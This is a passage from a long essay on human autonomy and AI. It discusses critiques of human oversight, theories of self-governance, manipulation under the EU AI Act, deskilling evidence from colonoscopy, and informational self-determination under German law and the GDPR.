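Some critics believe that requiring human oversight can do more harm than not requiring it. Ben Green, whose 2022 article Wilson and colleagues quote, argues that such policies rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green says the policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". An authority that would hesitate to let faulty software decide about benefits may buy it if an official has to approve each result. If the official rarely catches the faults, the authority has a bad system that looks safe and an official to blame when it goes wrong. Adding a nominal reviewer may even mean that a decision loses legal protections that cover only fully automated ones.

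Wilson and colleagues call the public side of this practice "humanwashing", after the greenwashing of polluting products. They advise readers who come across a "human in the loop" to look for evidence that this person affects the decisions.

Sterz and colleagues also point out the irony that organisations often buy AI systems because they expect them to decide better than human experts, and then appoint those same experts to correct the systems.

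One reply is that these criticisms apply to bad oversight, and that organisations can design it better. For example, a bank could have its employee assess an application before seeing the score, so that the score doesn't influence her assessment. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people look for errors and another correct them, so that spotting an error doesn't create extra work for the person who spots it. Explanations can also help. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found in an experiment on parole decisions that fairness explanations made the decisions fairer.

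In selective prediction, a system answers only when it is confident enough and otherwise leaves the case to a person. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study with clinicians, found that this limits the damage from automation bias but increases false negatives, cases in which people miss something that is there. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed illness is than a false alarm.

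An organisation can also test its overseers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that the usual methods of compliance testing are poorly suited to requirements such as Article 14. Checking that people understand a system and resist automation bias is harder than checking that it has a stop button. The measures that Beck and colleagues used would be a good start. A bank could mix invented applications with deliberately wrong scores into an employee's normal work and count how many of the wrong scores she accepts. It would also have to count how many correct scores she rejects, because someone who rejected every score would catch every error.

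The reply rebuts the view that oversight is hopeless, but it also concedes much of Green's point. If oversight works only under some conditions, organisations that rely on it should show that theirs meets those conditions, preferably before they start using the system. Design also has limits. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and theories of good work, recommends jobs in which overseers find their contribution meaningful and can master the task. It acknowledges that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from doing the job badly.

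### Which humans?

Even if the bank's oversight passes every test, that doesn't show that human autonomy is safe, because the tests are about the employee and most readers will take "human autonomy" to mean the applicant's.

"Humans" could refer to at least five parties in this case: the employee who uses the software, the bank that operates it and can replace it, the applicant who has to live with the result, a government that could restrict or ban such software, and humanity as a whole. Humanity might be said to have control as long as AI systems in general do what some people want, although it could lose influence gradually without any single system escaping. Each of these parties can have control while others lack it. A government that forced the bank to use a particular scoring system would increase its own control and reduce the bank's.

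Writers on oversight usually have the user or the operator in mind. Xie and Cullen observe that the standard examples are professionals, such as a clinician who approves a diagnosis or a financial analyst who authorises a transaction. But most people encounter AI in daily life, as the audience of a recommendation system or the subject of an official decision. Wilson and colleagues note that hardly anyone describes the subjects of a decision as "in the loop". Xie and Cullen propose teaching everyone, from school onwards, the awareness and judgement that oversight requires. This could help people who use a chatbot or a news feed, but it would do little for a loan applicant, because she has no access to the system used in the decision.

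The argument from oversight works much better when the person who controls the system is also the person whose plans are at stake. If someone asks an AI agent to book her holiday, sets the budget, checks the itinerary and can cancel it before she pays, her ability to intervene protects her autonomy. Prunkl's example of Sarah and her shopping has the same structure. The human control reading is plausible for personal assistants and driver assistance, but it becomes less plausible the more a system's decisions affect people who do not control it.

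The bank's employee sometimes acts on the applicant's behalf, much as a doctor who reviews an AI diagnosis acts for the patient, and the applicant is surely better off with a conscientious employee than with none. But the employee is still deciding for her. If protecting her interests were enough for autonomy, an adult whose kind guardian made all her decisions would still be autonomous. The employee also works for the bank, whose interests may conflict with the applicant's.

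Another possible defence is that people should be judged by people, whoever the judges are. Many would rather be refused a loan by a human than by a machine. That may be a reasonable demand for respect or accountability, but having a human decide gives the applicant no more say over her life.

### What it means to lose control

The usual discussion of "loss of control", including that of Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the International AI Safety Report, obscures these differences. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that such accounts rarely include a definition of control, and they define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, provided that the outcome is not a foregone conclusion. By this definition, people don't control the sunrise, which happens whatever they do, or whether they win the lottery without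 cheating.

Control in this sense has four requirements. People must be able to set and revise goals. They must be able to repeatedly observe their situation, decide what to do and act. They need enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and the people and tools they rely on must not work against their goals. An AI system can interfere with any of these. For example, courts can struggle to establish the facts if AI-generated evidence is so easy to produce that it arrives faster than they can check it. The courts then lose some control, although no AI system has gained any.

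Chin and colleagues conclude that one should always specify who has control and at what level. A delivery company controls which parcels go where, while its drivers control how they steer their trucks. Likewise, the bank controls its lending, and the employee controls individual decisions within the bank's rules. The applicant can set the goal of opening a workshop, but whether she achieves it depends largely on a system that serves the bank's goals.

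The same difference appears in a real case that Chin and colleagues mention. Between 2013 and 2019, the Dutch authorities used AI to flag supposedly high-risk applicants for welfare payments, and thousands of families were falsely accused of fraud. An official's power to switch the system off would not have helped a family that had already been accused.

This analysis creates a problem for the human control reading because it separates control over AI from control over one's own life, and a person can have either without the other. If the applicant could easily get a fair loan elsewhere, she would not need any influence over the bank's software. The employee may have full authority over the software but very little over her own working life.

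The definition has two weaknesses. It is too demanding as a standard for what people owe one another, because a bank that refuses a loan after fairly assessing a hopeless business plan has not wronged the applicant, even though she fails to achieve her goal. It also sets few requirements for where a person's goals come from. Chin and colleagues count it as a loss of control when a recommendation system radicalises someone who wants to live in a peaceful society, because the new aims conflict with that wish. But if the system had changed that wish too, the person could pursue violent aims consistently and successfully, and the definition would still count them as being in control.

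## Autonomy as rational self-governance

On the rational self-governance reading, autonomy depends on whether people endorse their own wishes on reflection. An AI system that alters someone's wishes can therefore damage her autonomy even if she uses it freely and could switch it off at any time. An account of autonomy as control does not explain what she loses in such a case.

### Kant's stricter standard

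Modern accounts of self-governance owe much to Kant, though his standard was stricter. For Kant, the will is autonomous when it gives itself the moral law. People act on maxims, which are personal principles such as "I will break a promise whenever it saves me money". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a maxim can become a moral law only if any rational being would agree to it, whatever her circumstances. The maxim about promises fails because promises would be worthless if everyone followed it. Someone who keeps her promise on these grounds obeys a law that comes from her own reason.

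Kant's word for the opposite of autonomy is heteronomy, or rule by something external. Orders from a king or a priest are external in this sense, and so are a person's own feelings and inclinations. Suppose the loan applicant wants to open a workshop because she loves making furniture. That love can't make her decision autonomous in Kant's sense, even if the decision is morally fine. Most writers on AI, however, mean personal autonomy by "autonomy", and for them a plan based on a lifelong interest is a clear example.

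Personal autonomy can also include people whom Kant's standard excludes. A swindler who has thought about his greed and approves of it may govern himself competently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Lucas Swaine finds this unacceptable and proposes an "ethical autonomy" that ties self-rule to moral character. Few AI guidelines need such a demanding standard, because they are meant to protect users from interference rather than to improve their character.

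The guidelines do share one of Kant's conclusions. Kant thought that the capacity for self-legislation entitles every person to respect. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, lists duties that follow from this, including not undermining other people's rational agency by coercion, deception or paternalistic interference. The EU expert group's ban on AI systems that coerce, deceive or manipulate people is very similar to this duty, and a company can accept the ban without sharing Kant's view of feelings.

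### Wanting to want something

Contemporary theories of personal autonomy began in the 1970s with Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin. They wanted to explain which decisions deserve protection from people who think they know better. They argued that a decision deserves this protection when it fits the person's own values and commitments.

Frankfurt expressed this idea in terms of desires about desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as place a bet. A second-order volition is a person's wish that a certain first-order desire move her to act. A person acts autonomously if she acts on a desire that she wants to be moved by. Frankfurt's best-known example, which a Pomona College course page summarises, is an unwilling addict, who takes a drug although he wants to act on a different desire. Frankfurt contrasts people who have second-order volitions with the "wanton", who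 has none and doesn't care which desire he acts on.

One objection is that someone could tamper with the second-order volitions too. A hypnotist could give a woman a desire for a sports car and also make her approve of that desire. Her desires would then fit together as Frankfurt requires, but hardly anyone would call her purchase autonomous. Gerald Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, can exclude such cases. He requires that a person identify with the influences that motivate her, and that the process by which she comes to identify with them meet certain procedural constraints. A constraint against hypnosis would rule out the sports car purchase.

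The meaning of "identifying" with a motive is also unclear. If it only means admitting that the motive is one's own, the unwilling addict may do that too. If it means approving of the motive, the standard is too high, because most people have faults they would rather not have but that are thoroughly their own.

Another difficulty is that a second-order wish seems to need a third-order wish to certify it, and so on without end. Frankfurt replied that the series stops when a person commits herself without reservation and sees no reason to deliberate further. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) contrasts this structural answer with the procedural one of Dworkin and John Christman. The procedural answer seems better suited to questions about AI, because a user's confidence in an opinion does not show whether she reasoned her way to it or picked it up from a feed.

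### Christman's test of non-alienation

Christman no longer requires people to approve of their values. According to *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, his revised test counts a value as a person's own if she would not feel alienated from it after critical reflection. She would be alienated from it if she found it incompatible with her sense of who she is and could not fit it into an acceptable story of her life. The reflection must be undistorted, continue over time and under a range of conditions, and take into account how she came to hold the value.

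The test is hypothetical, so people don't have to examine every motive before they act. This helps answer an objection from the philosopher Sarah Buss, who points out that spontaneous acts often express people's deepest concerns better than considered ones. A man who drops everything to visit a sick friend passes Christman's test if he would stand by the impulse on reflection. The woman with the sports car would probably fail it once she learned about the hypnotist.

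However, the test is harder to apply when someone endorses a value but not the way she acquired it. Suppose a woman's parents forced her to practise the piano for ten years. She resents what they did but now loves music and would not want to give it up. It seems odd to deny that the love is hers. But if her present attachment is enough to make it hers, then political opinions that a platform secretly instilled in a user would also be the user's own, provided that she liked them when she found out. Christman can reply that such a user's reflection is probably still distorted. That may be true, but he would have to show it without assuming that the new opinions are inauthentic.

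Prunkl infers from this test that observing users' behaviour is not enough to establish whether a system manipulates them. AI companies would also have to find out whether users endorse their decisions when they have a chance to reflect. The records of clicks and viewing time that platforms collect don't contain this information.

### Does it matter what a person chooses?

Frankfurt, Dworkin and Christman have procedural theories, which assess how people relate to their values or came to hold them and place no limits on what those values are. Substantive theories also require something more specific, such as self-respect or real independence from other people's power. A related view is that autonomy partly consists in being able to recognise and respond to the norms that apply to one's choices. Knutzen (2020) contrasts this view with procedural theories in *The Trouble with Formal Views of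 Autonomy*.

The philosopher Marina Oshana argues against procedural theories with the example of a wife who is the "angel of the house". The wife has no say in the family's finances or major decisions, and she has none of the skills or connections that would let her leave. She has thought about this life, finds it wholly satisfying and did not choose it out of a belief that she is inferior. She therefore passes a procedural test, but Oshana denies that she is autonomous, because she lacks the power to run her own life.

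A different example of Oshana's can be used against substantive theories. A woman joins a monastic order that controls every part of her daily life, and the choice fits her deepest values. Oshana says that she is not autonomous either. But a vow she took after years of reflection is surely her own decision, and a theory that discounts it could encourage others to protect her from herself. Freyenhagen (2015) explains that liberal political theorists prefer accounts without built-in values because they fear that a government with a favoured idea of the good life would try to "force people to be free".

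Defenders of procedural theories have another reply to cases like Oshana's. Christman (2025), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, doubts that the victims of oppression in these cases would meet the conditions for genuine reflection. That doubt is plausible for many real people, but Oshana can stipulate that the angel of the house meets those conditions.

The two sides may be talking partly about different things. The nun chose autonomously to enter the convent, but she has little authority over her life there. Someone who hands his diary, diet and friendships to an AI assistant could be in a similar position. On a procedural theory, he is autonomous as long as he would endorse the arrangement on reflection. Oshana would ask whether he could still run his life without the assistant if he changed his mind. The rational self-governance reading is closer to the procedural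 side, and substantive theories that make autonomy depend on social relationships raise further issues about power.

### Competence, authenticity and agency

Most accounts of self-governance require both competence and authenticity, and someone can have one without the other. For example, a well-informed, clear-headed investor may be pursuing an ambition that an employer instilled in her. A patient may know exactly what matters to him but be confused about which treatment would achieve it.

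Prunkl divides autonomy differently, into authenticity and agency. The threats to authenticity are manipulation, deception and adaptive preferences. AI can reduce agency by restricting people's freedom, as mass surveillance does, or by taking away opportunities, as when biased software keeps patients from health care. Prunkl also mentions well-meaning paternalism by AI systems, which is mostly a future risk, and people losing the competence to make decisions by routinely leaving them to AI.

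Competence fits awkwardly into this division. An investor who can no longer read a balance sheet without help has as many options as before, and nobody has tampered with her values. She can't act well on those values, which is presumably why Prunkl lists her problem under agency, but the remedy would be practice rather than more freedom. Assessments of AI systems are therefore clearer if they treat competence separately. Agency also goes beyond rational self-governance, because it depends on opportunities that a person may lack even if she reasons well.

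### How a recommender system can narrow a taste

Adaptive preferences, like those of the employee who lost interest in the management jobs she was never offered, show why authenticity is hard to assess. A recommender system can change people's preferences in the same way without their noticing that any options are unavailable.

Suppose Nadia joins a music service with ten million songs. She likes both jazz and Turkish folk music, but the service has little data on people who listen to folk, so most of its early suggestions are jazz. She plays them because they are there. The software treats each play as evidence of her taste and suggests more jazz. A year later she tells a friend that folk music never really interested her.

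On Frankfurt's account, nothing is wrong if Nadia wholeheartedly approves of her taste. Christman's test depends on how she would react if she understood how the suggestions had shaped it. She might be glad to have discovered so much jazz, or dismayed to have dropped the songs her grandmother taught her. Her reflection could still be distorted, because she can't easily miss music that the service never showed her. On a substantive theory, her autonomy also depends on whether she had an adequate choice in the first place.

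People lose interest in music for many reasons, so a change of taste doesn't prove harm. Prunkl cites early research suggesting that recommendations can lead people to adapt their preferences, and thinks automation bias may strengthen the effect. To find out whether this had happened to Nadia, the company could explain to some of its users how it selects songs, offer them a wider mix for a few months and ask which selection they would rather keep. It could not compare her taste with one formed without filtering, because nobody can browse ten million songs. The realistic alternative is a different filter, preferably one she can inspect and reset.

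### Manipulation and the ban in Article 5

Manipulation is influence, often covert, that targets and exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. It doesn't have to involve lying. Suppose a lender's app detects that the workshop owner accepts worse terms late at night, just after she has paid her bills, and sends its offers then. The offers are accurate and she is free to refuse them. But the app influences her decision by exploiting her tiredness rather than giving her a reason to borrow, and this would probably work less well if the app disclosed it.

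Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be intentional. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, mention one account that stresses the manipulator's intentions and another that stresses carelessness. The second fits many AI systems better. The lender's engineers may have only told the software to find the time of day when customers accept the most offers, and carelessly failed to consider that this might be when customers are tired.

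Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulation of this kind since February 2025. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if three further conditions hold. The system must materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate provision bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely.

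It is uncertain whether the lender's app would break this law. The law's list of vulnerabilities does not include ordinary tiredness, though it might cover the borrower's financial situation. The technique may count as purposefully manipulative, but a court could decide that a slightly more expensive loan is not a significant harm.

The harm condition also means that the ban does not match the idea of self-governance. An app that used the same tricks to make people save for retirement would bypass their judgement just as the lender's app does, but it would leave them better off and would be very unlikely to violate Article 5. Kant would still have objected to it. The condition is sensible in a law that carries large fines, because without it regulators would have to pursue every pushy advertisement. But a company can comply with Article 5 without respecting its customers' capacity to decide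 for themselves.

### Endoscopists who had worked with AI

The most striking evidence about competence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI for detecting polyps in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether it used AI. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 examinations after the change to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to the system.

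The main measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, and it had no control clinics without AI. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Poland had also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, who may have differed in ways the data did not capture. The clinics with the highest initial detection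 rates had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

Other measures were less alarming. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but the drop was not statistically significant, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* reaches a more reassuring conclusion from a different study of AI-assisted colonoscopy, by Okumura and colleagues.

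Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to such support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. An inattentive doctor might recover within days of the AI's removal, whereas one who had forgotten how to recognise a flat adenoma would need retraining. The study doesn't show which explanation is right. Both would reduce competence in practice, because a doctor who overlooks adenomas she wants to find is less able to do what she values. But that wouldn't show that her values had changed or that she was less able to govern the rest of her life.

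With AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is more than the 22.4% they found without it in the same period but less than the 28.4% recorded before the clinics had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefits of AI because the doctors in the comparison group had also been working with it.

### Writers who adopted a chatbot's opinion

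Evidence about authenticity is scarcer, because it is harder to find out whether someone's opinion is their own than to count adenomas. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) in which people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant that the researchers had biased for or against social media, while a control group had no such assistant. Participants with a biased assistant were more likely to argue for the position it was biased towards, and to favour that position when the researchers asked for their own views afterwards.

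Only 10% of participants detected the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and only 30% did when it contradicted their opinion. The first figure is not very surprising, since people seldom look for bias in a text they agree with. The second is more worrying because these participants had a reason to be suspicious. Most participants also thought the assistant was knowledgeable about the topic.

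The experiment shows that a writing tool can influence what people say they believe without their being aware of it. This threatens authenticity, but it does not establish that the new opinions were inauthentic. Some participants may have accepted a good argument, and others may have talked themselves into a view by writing it down. To apply Christman's test, the researchers would have had to tell participants about the bias and see whether they still held the opinion after thinking it over. The survey also took place after a single writing task, so it can't show whether the change lasted.

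Months of use might have a larger effect than one session, or people might learn to discount the assistant's opinions.

### An argument about decision support

Buijsman and colleagues combine findings like these into an argument about people who use AI to make decisions, such as doctors, judges and financial advisers. They focus on domain-specific autonomy, the capacity for self-governed action within one area of skill. A doctor can lose some of this autonomy at work and remain fully in charge of her private life.

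The argument begins with how people use tools. Someone digging with a shovel pays attention to the ground and thinks about the shovel only if it breaks. With a more complex machine, training replaces this direct feedback. Radiologists, for example, learn to recognise when a patient has spoiled a scan by moving or breathing. AI systems usually give no comparable warning. They can be wrong with great confidence, and users rarely know which patterns in the data produced an answer. A user therefore can't tell when to rely on the system and when to question it, so she may confidently make a decision that goes against her own aims.

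Buijsman and colleagues also argue that, over time, reliance weakens the skills she would need to spot the errors. They cite financial professionals who reported knowing less about their customers' data as they relied more on AI, and students who used an AI tool to give feedback on one another's work and wrote shorter, more generic comments once it was gone. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that the student study did not examine long-term effects. It shows that the students depended on the tool, but not that using it left them less skilled than they would otherwise have been.

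The last part of the argument concerns values. In one experiment, people who had classified medical images with a biased AI system kept making more errors after the researchers removed it. Buijsman and colleagues expect that repeated use of AI could change people's opinions and values in a similar way. They consider this worse than a loss of skill because it is harder to detect and repair. They propose that a change of values can be authentic only if the person could in principle become aware of it, since otherwise she can't judge whether it suits her.

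This condition does not fully support the argument built on it. Most participants in the writing experiment did not notice the bias, but they could have become aware of it if the researchers had simply told them. Many ordinary changes of outlook, such as those that come with age or a move to another country, also go unnoticed for years. The argument would be stronger if it rested on who was responsible for the lack of awareness, since a company may know how its assistant is biased and not tell users, whereas nobody hides the effects of growing older.

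Buijsman and colleagues think better design can prevent much of the damage. They recommend giving people and AI separate tasks instead of asking people to correct the AI. In a Swedish breast screening study, one radiologist and one AI system examined the images independently, and a warning from either was enough to refer the patient for further tests. This detected more cancers than the usual two radiologists did, and the radiologist kept practising the whole skill. Where people and AI must share a task, as in programming, regular practice without AI might preserve skills. Systems could also warn users when a case is unlike those in the training data.

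To protect authenticity, they suggest deliberate friction, meaning small interruptions that make people stop and consider whether they agree, but admit that these measures need more testing. Users could easily end up clicking through the interruptions without reading them, as many do with cookie banners.

### Influence and reliance that people can accept

A sceptic of these worries might say that if outside influence destroyed autonomy, no one would ever have had any, because every preference has outside causes. Parents, teachers, friends and advertisers shape people long before any chatbot does.

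This is a good argument against the idea of a self untouched by others, but none of the theories above depends on that idea. Christman's test allows any influence that a person could accept after proper reflection, including reflection on the influence itself. A teacher who gives a student arguments and lets her disagree improves her ability to judge the teacher's own views. The lender's app gives its customers no such help. The distinction can be useful even though many cases will fall in between. Early childhood is a hard one, since children acquire values before they can assess them.

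A more practical objection is that relying on AI can itself be an autonomous choice, just as Sarah's decision to delegate her shopping was. Christman refers to the philosopher Joel Anderson's work on the "scaffolding" that autonomy needs, which includes other people, technology and the built environment. A man with a poor memory governs his life better with an app that reminds him of his plans. Buijsman and colleagues agree that some losses of skill don't matter. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided may be better off if she produces better software with AI, much as most adults manage well with a calculator and rusty mental arithmetic. But they add that calculators are far more reliable than AI, and that a calculator's serious failures are easier to notice.

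Whether reliance is autonomous therefore depends partly on what people know when they choose it and partly on which ability they give up. A programmer who stops writing routine code can still decide what her software should do and whether it works. If she also lets an assistant decide which projects are worth her time, she may gradually lose the judgement she needs to reconsider the arrangement. Her original choice could still have been autonomous, like the nun's vow, but it would not guarantee that she governs herself ten years later.

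The defence also works only for people who, like Sarah, made the choice themselves. The endoscopists in Poland did not decide whether to use AI, because the system switched on or off according to the date. Many employees are in a similar position when their employer adopts a new tool.

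## Autonomy as control over personal data

Informational self-determination became part of constitutional law because of a census that West Germany planned for 1983. Residents had to report their religious affiliation, main source of income, occupation, journey to work, rent and type of heating, among other things, and anyone who refused risked a fine. Rouvroy and Poullet (2009) note in *The Right to Informational Self-Determination and the Value of Self-Development* that parliament passed the Census Act unanimously.

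Statistical offices wanted the answers for planning, but the act also let municipalities use some of them to correct their registers of residents, and it let the offices pass individual records, without names, to other authorities. Many citizens objected, and some challenged the act in court. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the challenge in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983).

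### The census judgment

The complainants relied partly on older freedoms, but these arguments failed. The court held that the inviolability of the home prevents officials from entering a flat but not from asking how it is heated. It also held that freedom of expression protects opinions and so does not cover census answers, which are statements of fact.

The complainants had more success with the general right of personality, which the court derives from two guarantees in the German constitution, human dignity and the free development of one's personality. Earlier judgments had implied that people may decide how much of their personal life to disclose. The court extended this authority to the disclosure and use of all personal data. BvD (2023), the German association of data protection officers, traces the name of the new right to a 1971 report by Wilhelm Steinmüller and colleagues.

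The court justified the extension by pointing to computers. Officials who once had to search paper files could now keep data indefinitely, retrieve it within seconds and combine it with data from elsewhere into a profile that the person concerned could not check. Someone who can't tell what others know about her can't predict how they will treat her. If she worries that unusual behaviour will stay on record, she will probably avoid it. The court gave the example of a citizen who stays home from a demonstration because she expects the authorities to record who attends. This reduces both her freedom to act on her own decisions and her participation in democracy.

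This argument fits open surveillance better than secret surveillance, because people who don't know they are being watched have no reason to change what they do. The loan applicant may have lived as she pleased while companies collected data about her. She was harmed later, when the bank used the data to refuse her a loan. The judgment also covers her case, but on the separate ground that people lack control over the accuracy and use of their data.

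The Federal Constitutional Court held that the right does not give people absolute control over "their" data, because personal data "mirrors social reality" and doesn't belong to one person alone. The applicant's debt to a timber merchant, for example, is also a fact about the merchant. The state may restrict the right for an overriding public interest, provided that a clear and proportionate law sets out the restriction and includes safeguards. Normally the law must also specify what the data is for. The court relaxed this condition for statistics, since nobody can foresee every use of a census, but required officials to keep the answers confidential and anonymize them as soon as possible.

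By these standards, the census questions were lawful, but most of the data sharing was not. The court struck down the comparison with the registers of residents because it mixed statistics with administration, so citizens could not foresee who would use their answers or for what purpose. The act forbade officials to use the answers against the person who gave them, but the court found this protection too weak. It also demanded changes to the procedure, such as keeping census officials from working close to their own homes, where they might learn their neighbours' secrets. The court had already suspended the census in April 1983, months before the judgment, and the authorities held one in 1987 (poklaszlo, 2023, *The birth of informational self-determination*).

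The right therefore entitled Germans to know why the state was asking what rent they paid, and to have it use the answer only for that purpose. It never let them decide whether to answer. This is much less than the word "self-determination" suggests, and it explains why the definition includes the words "in principle".

### Westin's claim and Westin's states

Sixteen years earlier, in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), the American scholar Alan Westin had defined privacy as people's claim to determine "when, how, and to what extent" others receive information about them. In *Social and Political Dimensions of Privacy* (2003), he added that the claim covers what others do with the information. This broader definition is close to the German right, but the German court was protecting a person's freedom to develop and act rather than defining privacy.

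This difference affects a common objection to Westin, that privacy can't be the same as control over information. Someone who willingly publishes every detail of her life has full control over her information but hardly any privacy. Austin (2019), in *Re-reading Westin*, replies that people usually quote only the first sentence of Westin's definition. The rest describes privacy as a temporary withdrawal from society into one of four states: solitude, intimacy within a small group, anonymity in a crowd, or reserve, in which other people tactfully refrain from asking. To claim privacy is to claim the right to choose between such a state and disclosure.

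The objection has less force against control as an account of autonomy. The woman who publishes everything has given up her privacy, but she still has informational self-determination because she decided for herself what others know about her. For the same reason, a company can't show that it respects this kind of autonomy just by keeping data secret. A bank that keeps its customers' data completely confidential, but uses it for purposes they never agreed to, still denies them control over it.

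### What the GDPR gives the loan applicant

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, turns the idea into detailed rules. Any use of personal data must have at least one of six legal bases. Consent is one, and others include a contract with the person, a legal obligation, and a company's "legitimate interests", unless the person's interests outweigh them. A bank can often check an applicant's credit on one of these other grounds, so her refusal to consent may not stop the check.

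The regulation also gives people rights they can use after a company has obtained their data. The loan applicant could use them as follows.

| Right | What she can do | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Refuse or withdraw permission | It matters only if the company relies on consent |
| Access | Find out what data the bank and its suppliers hold on her | She has to know which companies to ask |
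| Correction | Make a company correct an error, such as a debt she has already paid | A low score based on accurate data may contain no error to correct |
| Erasure | Make a company delete data that it no longer needs or holds unlawfully | The company may keep what it needs for legal duties or claims |
| Objection | Ask a company to stop a use based on its legitimate interests, for reasons to do with her situation | The company can continue if it has compelling grounds |
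| Article 22 | Avoid a significant decision based solely on automated processing | Exceptions cover contracts, national laws and explicit consent |

Most of the other rights depend on the right of access, because people can't correct or object to data they don't know about. The regulation helps by requiring companies that obtained people's data from someone else to inform them. The right of access can also help in disputes that are not about privacy. For example, Uber drivers used access requests to defend their rights as workers, according to *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026).

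### When a credit score is a decision

Article 22 seems to cover the applicant's situation, but for years it was unclear what counted as an automated "decision". A case very similar to hers settled part of this question. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but said the factors and their weights were a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

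In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, rejected that last defence. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party, such as a bank, "draws strongly" on the score. The referring German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the case as the CJEU's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

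The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the logic behind the score, because it would not have decided anything. The bank would have to explain that logic but usually couldn't, because it wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score, so each company could have referred OQ to the other.

The ruling means that such scoring is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. Where a company relies on a contract or explicit consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised SCHUFA's scoring, and it did not give OQ a right to a loan.

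The ruling helps the loan applicant most if an outside agency calculated her score, because she is then in almost the same position as OQ. In the original example, however, the bank's own software produces the score and an employee can override it. The bank will say that a person made the decision. She could reply that the employee draws strongly on the score, and the court's broad idea of a "decision" supports her. But the gap that worried the judges is smaller here, because the bank can explain its own software. Another court might therefore distinguish the cases, and the outcome would then depend heavily on whether the employee ever disagrees with the score.

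Even if she won completely, she would get only human intervention, an explanation and a chance to argue her case. These would help her correct a mistake or improve her next application, but they would not give her the control that informational self-determination promises over which facts about her the bank may consider.

### Inferences from other people's data

Credit scores also pose a difficulty for the idea of control over one's own data. According to the CJEU, SCHUFA assigns a person to a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes that she will behave as they did. Suppose 1,000 earlier borrowers shared an applicant's age group, postcode and type of employment, and 150 of them failed to repay. Based on their records, the agency might give her a 15% risk of default even though she has never missed a payment.

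Most of the information behind that figure concerns the other borrowers. She can't forbid the agency to use their data, and her own three facts are harmless and accurate, so she has nothing to correct. The 15% may also be accurate for the group. If she has some of her data erased, the agency may place her in a cruder group.

The German judges of 1983 partly foresaw this. They concluded that no personal data is insignificant any more, because computers can link data in unexpected ways. Even earlier critics, discussed in Albers (2024), *Zensus, Digitalisierung und Pfadänderungen im Datenschutz*, had argued that the private origin of data matters less than what others can learn from it and how they use it. Machine learning makes this criticism much more important, because a model can find patterns that nobody would have thought to look for.

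In February 2023, the same constitutional court ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that allowed the police to analyse their databases automatically. Hesse was already using a platform based on software from the American company Palantir. The court held that such analysis interferes with informational self-determination even if the police obtained every record lawfully, because linking records can produce new knowledge about people, including people with no connection to a crime. The interference becomes more serious as the police include more data and use more complex methods, and self-learning systems need special safeguards. The court found both laws unconstitutional because they allowed far-reaching analysis without requiring a sufficiently specific danger. It struck down Hamburg's law but let Hesse keep applying its own, with restrictions, until the end of September 2023 at the latest.

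The 2023 ruling makes informational self-determination more useful against AI by applying it to inference as well as data collection. The ruling limits when and how the police may analyse data, but it doesn't give each person in the database a veto. It is hard to see how it could, since an analysis that left out everyone who objected would be of little use for finding a suspect. For inferences, the right mainly limits what powerful organisations may do.

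### Data already used in training

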